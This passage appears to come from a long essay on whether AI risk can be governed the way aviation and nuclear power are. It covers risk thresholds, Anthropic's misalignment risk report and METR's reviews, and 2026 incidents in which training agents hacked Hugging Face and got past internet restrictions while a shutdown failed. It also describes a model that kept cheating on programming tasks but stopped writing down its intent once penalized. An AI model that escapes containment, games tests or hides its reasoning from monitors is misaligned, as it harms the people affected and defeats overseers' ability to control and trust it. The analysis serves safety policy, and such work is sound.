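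Good physicists make such errors. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no part in the reaction. The extra fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Some small probabilities are credible even if the argument for them might be wrong. The chance that a kettle will destroy the world is negligible even if I'm mistaken about how kettles work. Colliders are probably closer to the top row of the table, since a flaw in one safety argument would give no reason to expect a strangelet. AI could be much closer to the bottom row. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would take over unless its developers got its goals right should expect disaster if the safety argument fails. That person should therefore put the risk of disaster nearly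 as high as the chance that the argument is wrong.

### Russell's limit for AI

Stuart Russell, who wants developers to prove safety in advance, argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He was speaking to the journalist Damian Whitworth for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote the Book on AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast with Russell, also gives 1 in 100 million a year.

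Russell's nuclear comparison is shaky. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times looser than his figure. In another version, reported by Koch in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, the accepted risk of a meltdown is one in a million. Manufacturers calculate roughly that risk for the newest reactor designs, but no American regulator requires it. If Russell had started from the real benchmark and kept the same ratio between nuclear risk and extinction risk, he would have accepted an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

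Expected deaths give a better reason for his limit. The following table assumes eight billion people and ignores future generations:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | The NRC's benchmark for core damage |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | The level Britain calls "broadly acceptable" for one person |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | Russell's looser limit |
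| 1 in a billion | 8 | Russell's stricter limit |
| 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 | Britain's rule for accidents that kill 50, scaled up |
| 1 in 10^15 | 0.000008 | Kent's standard for colliders |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorts industrial risks into three bands. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public (or 1 in 1,000 for a worker) is intolerable, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't normally ask for further reductions. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, so a company can't stop reducing a risk just because it is below the upper limit.

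These bands apply to one person's risk, and they are misleading when the same accident would kill everybody. I would hardly notice an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying this year, but if all 8 billion of us faced it together, we should expect 8,000 deaths a year on average. The Executive set a separate limit for large accidents for this reason. It suggested in 2001 that a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Scaling that down in proportion to the number of deaths gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year for extinction. The Executive never meant its rule to cover extinction, but the calculation shows that Russell's limit is not especially strict by the standards of industrial safety.

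The limit is about as large as the natural risk of an asteroid strike like the one that killed off most dinosaurs, which happens roughly once in 100 million years. One could argue that a company shouldn't be allowed to double that risk. But people accept natural risks because they have no choice, which is a poor reason to accept an artificial one.

Current estimates of the risk from AI are far above Russell's figure. Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and Whitworth quotes estimates of catastrophe between 10% and 25% from three heads of AI companies. A 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's looser limit. Russell said that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". But these estimates are personal judgements, while aviation's limit applies to an analysis that a manufacturer has to defend in detail. The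 gap shows how worried some insiders are, but a regulator can't use it to judge how dangerous a particular model is.

Meeting the limit would be extremely hard. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if a developer's safety argument is wrong. To keep the overall risk below 1 in 100 million, the developer would need an argument with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being wrong. I doubt anyone has ever had an argument that reliable about a new technology. Russell's limit would therefore effectively ban systems powerful enough to pose the danger, at least for now.

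Russell also accepts that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy to define for an aircraft (Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026). According to NDTV, he advises governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. This resembles the FAA's approach, which allows a failure that might kill a few people to happen 100 times as often as one that would destroy the aircraft.

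### Thresholds that developers could use now

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence. He named it after Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project. Compton recalled that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did much of the relevant physics, said that this figure was a misunderstanding. It would still be useful for companies to publish their estimates with the calculations behind them, because others could then see which assumptions matter.

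Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung are more cautious in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which limits what a model may be able to do before the developer must add safeguards. They argue that a risk threshold addresses what people care about, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether to release a model. They would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and use the capability thresholds to make decisions.

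For example, using invented numbers, a government might decide that AI should add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Experts would then estimate how much a model could help a would-be attacker before the added risk exceeded that limit, and turn the estimate into a test. The estimate may be badly wrong, but the developer can at least check in a laboratory whether its model passes the test.

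Most existing rules let developers set limits on risk without stating a probability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, but they didn't promise to express that point as a probability. The European code of practice asks signatories to define levels of risk by what a model can do, and makes numerical estimates optional.

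### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk estimates

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered whether its most capable models might be misaligned and sabotage safety research, leave backdoors in code, escape, or interfere with governments. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had previously rated the risk "very low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change.

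The structure looks like a probabilistic risk assessment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, explains that Anthropic splits misalignment into three types, breaks each into factors and multiplies them:

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
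| Unknown, severe, present in nearly all situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, present only in some situations | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with likelihood | Low |

Readers can't multiply probabilities that are given only in words. In the middle row, if "very low" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat low" means 1 in 4, the product is 1 in 400. If they mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, the product is 1 in 100,000. Both readings seem reasonable, but their products differ by a factor of 250. Readers also can't tell how much the risk rose when Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low".

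Several of the factors also rely on the same claim by Anthropic, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to watch and test them. If that claim is false, Anthropic may have missed the misalignment, and its monitors may also fail to stop the harm. One error would then defeat several safeguards that look separate, as the flood did at Fukushima. Anthropic lists this possibility among the assessment's limitations.

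The evaluation group METR examined the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

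In Ord's terms, the reviewers doubted the argument but thought that disaster was unlikely even if the argument was wrong, because the models weren't capable enough. That is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but not very reassuring about their successors. This reason for thinking AI is safe gets weaker with every more capable model, whereas a reactor's containment doesn't get weaker when the operator improves the turbine.

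Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, whereas an aircraft maker can't veto what the FAA writes about its planes. Anthropic used neither right, and METR says its conclusions stayed the same after Anthropic's comments.

METR got much more access for its review of a separate danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nine months earlier, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February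 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. A developer and a well-informed reviewer could still disagree about whether a model had passed a capability threshold, even though such thresholds are supposed to be easier to check than probabilities.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that it is too early to talk about verification because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. For instance, when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught it to pass. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that rival labs can copy what works and independent scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

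This seems the right priority. The FAA could write its one-in-a-billion rule because it had decades of accident records and manufacturers knew how often their pumps and valves failed. AI developers have only begun to collect equivalent data, and most of it is still private.

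## Whether AI can be made safe by learning from accidents

Investigators spent decades working out why aircraft crashed, which gave aviation its detailed accident records. Airlines and manufacturers fixed most of the faults, and flying became far safer. AI companies now describe their own failures as lessons too, but AI lacks some of the conditions that made this method work for aircraft.

### How aviation learns from crashes and near misses

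In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own crews, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses, failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before it shares the lessons. NASA cannot punish anyone. The FAA can, but it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

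The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It doesn't write aviation's safety rules, so it has no rules of its own to defend. Federal law stops victims' lawyers from using its conclusions in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies and crews to cooperate.

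Investigators sometimes need several failures to find a cause. In 1991 a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed in Colorado, killing 25 people, and investigators couldn't determine why. Another crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. In 1996 the pilots of a third 737 regained control after a similar upset and could describe it. The NTSB concluded in 1999 that a jammed valve had probably moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' commands. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to fit a redesigned rudder system within six years.

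Since 1997 the aviation industry has also looked for dangers before anyone gets hurt. Airlines, unions and government agencies pool data from ordinary flights, as Higgins explains in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. For instance, analysts can see that approaches to a particular runway are becoming too fast or badly aligned. The airlines agreed at the start not to compete on safety.

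Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated how the danger to passengers has fallen worldwide:

| Period | Chance of death each time a passenger boards |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The last figure is 39 times better than the first. In 2024 the world's airlines had seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or about one in 5.8 million, according to their trade association, IATA. For passengers on American airlines, Higgins puts the risk of death below 1 in 98 million. Some of the improvement came from better engines and navigation rather than from accident investigations.

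Collecting safety data doesn't prevent accidents unless someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. In about the three years before the crash, helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times. The head of the NTSB said inaction by government agencies had contributed to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026).

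The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March 2025, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. Later recommendations have had less effect. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the board rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations. The FAA still hadn't agreed to require a system that could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision.

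### What changed after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry had missed a warning much as TWA had. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to warn the owners of similar plants. No warning had gone out by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

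A presidential commission put much of the blame on training, procedures and the industry's attitude to safety. The NRC then required changes at every American plant, and the owners made others themselves:

- Operators began to train on simulators that closely matched their own control rooms.
- Emergency procedures had required operators to work out which accident they were facing. The new ones started from symptoms, such as falling water levels, so that operators could protect the core before they knew the cause.
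- Each shift got an engineer whose job was to advise during an emergency.
- The owners founded an industry institute, which collects reports of malfunctions from all the plants and circulates the lessons.

The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. No American core has melted since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of learning, because the fleet's record is too short to infer much about such a rare event.

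### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Aviation and nuclear power could learn from accidents because society survived each failure, failures were common enough to study, investigators could trace them to a cause, and the machines changed slowly enough that the lessons still applied.

Society has easily survived AI's failures so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage, and their developer could shut them down. But society could survive hundreds of such failures and then not survive one involving, for instance, an engineered pathogen or a system that nobody can switch off.

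Minor AI failures are plentiful, and developers can repeat a test thousands of times, which nobody can do with an air crash. But it is difficult to work out what these failures imply about the risk of catastrophe. In nuclear power, the NRC has since 1979 estimated how likely each serious malfunction was to end in core damage. Suppose that 1,000 reactor-years produce ten malfunctions, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing core damage. The implied rate of core damage is 10 × 1/100 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Regulators can estimate this rate without waiting for core damage to occur.

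To do the same calculation for AI, we would need to know the chance that an escaped model causes a catastrophe. Ten escapes add up to about a 1% risk if that chance is 1 in 1,000, but only 1 in 100 million if it is 1 in a billion. Engineers can estimate the figure for a reactor because they know which pumps and barriers were still working, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

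Investigators can partly trace an AI failure to its cause, because current models often write out their reasoning before they act. This record is a little like a cockpit recording. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety group that examined the July incident, attributed the agents' behaviour to a drive for high test scores and found no longer-term scheme. Such an explanation is useful, but it is less exact than finding a jammed valve, which engineers can test and redesign.

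Correcting a model can also remove the evidence of its faults, because a model, unlike an aircraft part, can learn to hide them. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI experimented with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalized it for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and carried on cheating.

The pace of change is the biggest obstacle to making AI safe by learning from accidents. The 737 entered service in 1968, and a better rudder was still worth fitting 34 years later. Frontier developers replace their best models within months. The new model may fail in ways its predecessor couldn't, so evidence that the old one was safe loses much of its value. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives this as a reason why AI can't easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and refers to the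 "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of capability.

Developers do have one advantage in speed, since they can change every copy of a model on their own servers within hours, though not copies that other people have downloaded.

### Whether small failures will give enough warning

Optimists expect AI to cause a series of limited accidents that frighten people into acting. The history of older industries gives this view some support. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people, and in August 1958 Congress passed the law that created the FAA. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that dangerous behaviour in AI appears gradually enough for people to respond.

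Whether they are right depends partly on how common warnings are. Suppose there are ten serious warnings for every catastrophe, and both happen at random. The chance that a catastrophe comes before any warning is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If governments act only after three warnings, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the third is 1 − (10/11)³, or about 25%. With 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, that chance falls to 0.3%. Nobody knows the real ratio for AI, and there could be fewer warnings per catastrophe as models become more powerful.

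A catastrophe may also be unlike anything that came before it. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic argument for this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties:

- Interactive complexity. The parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't follow at the time.
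- Tight coupling. One failure leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in.

A university is complex, but its staff have weeks to fix a mistake in the exam timetable. A reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. The operators at Three Mile Island saw that an indicator light had gone out and thought a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Each safety device engineers add is another part that can mislead someone or interact badly with the rest. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power, but thought aviation was worth keeping and improving.

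Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control disagreed. They found organizations that ran complex, fast-moving systems for years with very few serious accidents by training constantly and letting junior staff halt the work. Later events don't settle the argument. Chernobyl exploded two years after Perrow's book appeared, but American reactors have not had another meltdown. The theory is also hard to test, because it doesn't predict how often an inevitable accident should happen.

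Frontier training resembles the systems that worried Perrow, because large numbers of agents act at once on shared computers, faster than people can follow. If Perrow is right, fixing the cause of one incident will do little to prevent the next, which will come from a different combination of small faults. OpenAI seems to accept some of this. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that "Future incidents may not resemble this one" and commits the company to developing general remedies.

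Learning from accidents also works less well when rare, enormous losses account for most of the harm. Suppose every incident costs at least $1 million, and the chance that one costs more than *x* million dollars is *x*^(−1.1). The average incident then costs $11 million. After 100 incidents, there is an even chance that the worst one cost less than $92 million, but incidents above $92 million account for 64% of the expected cost. A developer could therefore study 100 incidents carefully without seeing any of the size that does most of the harm. If the chance were *x*^(−3) instead, incidents above the median worst loss in 100 would account for under 4% of the expected cost, and learning from experience would work well.

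Nuclear accidents follow the more dangerous pattern. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) analysed the cost of 175 nuclear accidents and found that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the others combined. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the largest losses became more extreme. The finding about the largest losses depends heavily on Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design. Still, it is what we would expect if the industry learned mainly from its frequent, smaller failures.

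### What OpenAI learned from its incidents in 2026

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", but it had missed earlier warnings. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, and OpenAI now says some early signals should have led to a faster response. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company that "multiple red flags" had come before the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

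In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes tighter isolation and much wider monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

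Weeks later, in September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the problem in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

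OpenAI had clearly learned to detect such behaviour. In the earlier case, nearly two months had passed between the first signs and a full investigation. But containment had failed again, and the system for stopping the run had failed too. Anyone judging by the August announcement alone would have overestimated how much the company had fixed.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October it decided to stop giving frontier models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

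In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought together the company's new safeguards for research, use by its own staff and public release. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. A separate control can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If that control had worked in September, OpenAI could have ended the run almost as soon as the monitors flagged it.

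Perrow's theory suggests that cutting off the internet is the better of these reforms, because it removes a dangerous connection instead of adding another device that has to work. But training without internet access is less realistic, and the company will still have to connect its models to the internet when customers use them.

### Who else learned, and whether they had to act

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Sharing news of near misses is supposed to lead other companies to check for similar problems. The case also shows that a developer can miss its own incidents until another company's failure prompts it to look.

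Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first suggested its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. By early September, Anthropic had disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks. Nolan adds that Anthropic built a tool to block escape attempts and cut off most outgoing internet traffic by default. Both companies made these changes voluntarily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

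Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI for the facts. In July, executives at other AI companies publicly demanded more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete, according to Fortune (2026). It published the report on 26 August, much faster than the NTSB, which took a year to investigate the Washington collision. METR and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day. But Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the two groups' work and given them data on only one week of the agents' activity. The NTSB, by contrast, can demand whatever records it needs.

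Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a similar investigator for AI. Common Dreams reports in *'Urgency Is Real'* that they argue no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. Their proposed body would investigate only serious incidents that met set criteria. It could compel testimony and documents, bring in groups such as METR, and protect some confidential information.

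The officials who did open inquiries were mostly looking for wrongdoing. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena over what he called a "complete lack of oversight" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A Senate subcommittee also began investigating how OpenAI had handled the breach (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Such inquiries can hold a company to account, but they also give its lawyers a reason to disclose as little as possible. Aviation reduces this conflict by keeping the safety investigation separate from lawsuits and prosecutions, which can still go ahead.

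Aviation's investigators took decades to build that trust, and a new AI agency would start without it. The agency would also need staff who understand frontier models, and most of these people work for the companies it would investigate or could earn far more there.

The biggest gap is in making other firms act on a lesson. Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other technology companies responded to the July attack by announcing a voluntary safety alliance. In *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen dismissed the idea that such efforts could replace government rules. OpenAI itself asked Congress in September for mandatory safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

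Congress hadn't passed such rules by early December. Lawmakers took two years to respond to the Grand Canyon collision, so it is too early to conclude that the warning failed, but frontier models may change a great deal in two years. If notice had been compulsory, OpenAI's rivals would have learned about the September escape, but only something like aviation's airworthiness directives could have made them check their own training systems for the same weakness.

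## Whether inspectors and competitors catch a firm that cuts corners

A regulator can order a repair only if it knows something is wrong. Boeing and the owner of the Fukushima plant each had evidence of a serious danger years before their disasters, but the regulators with the power to stop them failed to act in time. American reactor owners have a better record, partly because they inspect one another, and some people now want AI companies to copy them.

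### How the 737 MAX came to depend on one sensor

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with the A320neo, a fuel-efficient new jet from Airbus. Airlines already employed thousands of 737 pilots, so Boeing set out to build an aircraft they could fly after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so the requirement would have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone.

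The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted part of the tail to bring the nose back down. In the original design, MCAS acted only if the wings met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was also turning or climbing hard. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds, dropped the second condition and let it move the tail about four times as far. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the sides of the aircraft, but MCAS now depended on a reading from only one at a time.

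The FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. This rule didn't stop MCAS because Boeing rated a false activation as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would quickly recognize and correct it. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing kept the test result from the FAA, and no rule required the company to share it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

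The FAA was badly placed to find the problem itself, because it had handed much of the approval work to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the agency's behalf, and about 45 officials supervised them. In 2013 one of these employees agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would attract less scrutiny and avoid extra training. In 2016 one of them asked what a faulty sensor would do to MCAS and whether the software could activate repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed these concerns or didn't investigate them properly, and the FAA was never told. A faulty sensor and repeated activation later brought down two aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported signs of undue pressure.

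In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 persuaded the FAA to leave the flight-control software MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017.

The committee's staff blamed regulatory capture and described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Democrats wrote the report without Republicans, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records, and many FAA employees shared their concerns. In a 2020 survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% of those who replied thought the FAA delegated too much to industry, and 49% didn't expect safety concerns to be addressed.

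The FAA had used delegation for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the failure. It works if the manufacturer's employees tell the FAA what they know. At Boeing, the employees who were supposed to do this depended on the company for their pay and promotion.

### A forecast of fifteen more crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying from Bali to Jakarta struggled with a Boeing 737 MAX whose nose kept dropping. A mechanic had just fitted a faulty sensor, which was setting off MCAS, the software that automatically pushes the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the tail's motor. They landed safely, but the captain didn't write in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more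 than 20 times, and the jet crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA told pilots in an emergency directive to use the same switches. In December its engineers estimated that, without a fix to the software, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

The forecast of 15 crashes covered decades of flying by an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 25 years, that would mean one crash for every 8,000 years of service by a single aircraft. Only about 350 were flying that winter, so the forecast implied roughly a 1% chance of a crash in the next three months. The decision looks indefensible, but at those odds officials could tell themselves that Boeing would finish the fix before another crash.

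The real risk was almost certainly much higher. The engineers had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds, amid a confusing mass of alarms. They also had little reason to trust Boeing's account of how pilots would behave, which had just proved wrong the first time it was seriously tested.

On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut the power to the tail's motor, as the directive advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

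### The reforms and the court cases

US airlines couldn't fly the MAX for 20 months. Before flights resumed, the FAA made Boeing change MCAS to read both sensors, as World of Aviation reported. The new version can activate only once per event and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, an expense Boeing had spent years trying to spare its customers.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The law also gave the agency a say in which of their employees may act for it, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those employees. The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers because it has far too few engineers to do the work itself.

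In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA limited production and sent more inspectors to the factory, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates.

The criminal case took more than five years and ended without a trial of the company:

- In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to suspend the case if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and improved its compliance programme.
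- In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken this agreement. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.
- In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- The judge, Reed O'Connor, dismissed the case in November 2025. He warned that the deal would not ensure the safety of the flying public, but found no legal ground to refuse it, according to ArcaMax.
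- Victims' families appealed. In March 2026, in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), judges ruled that they had no power to review the merits of the dismissal, and in May they declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

The families have done better in civil courts. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded one family $29 million, according to BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026). That month Boeing also accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a public courtroom for the first time, as the widow of a UN worker listened, according to Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

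Boeing's managers have mostly escaped personal consequences. Prosecutors charged only one employee, the technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA over the manual, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A Delaware court has since dismissed a suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the 2024 blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

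The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, more than 100 times what the training discount on Southwest's first order would have cost. Like General Motors with its ignition switch, Boeing had a strong financial reason to be careful and still wasn't. The managers who wanted to avoid simulator training faced a definite cost and a deadline, while a crash must have seemed remote.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

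In 2008, TEPCO's engineers estimated that a 15.7-metre tsunami could hit Fukushima. They based this on a 2002 warning from government seismologists that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast. A senior executive, Sakae Muto, asked an engineering society to study the risk further and didn't order new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave its regulator the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

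Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 a commission appointed by parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It found that the industry had captured the regulators and used its greater knowledge to delay or weaken new rules.

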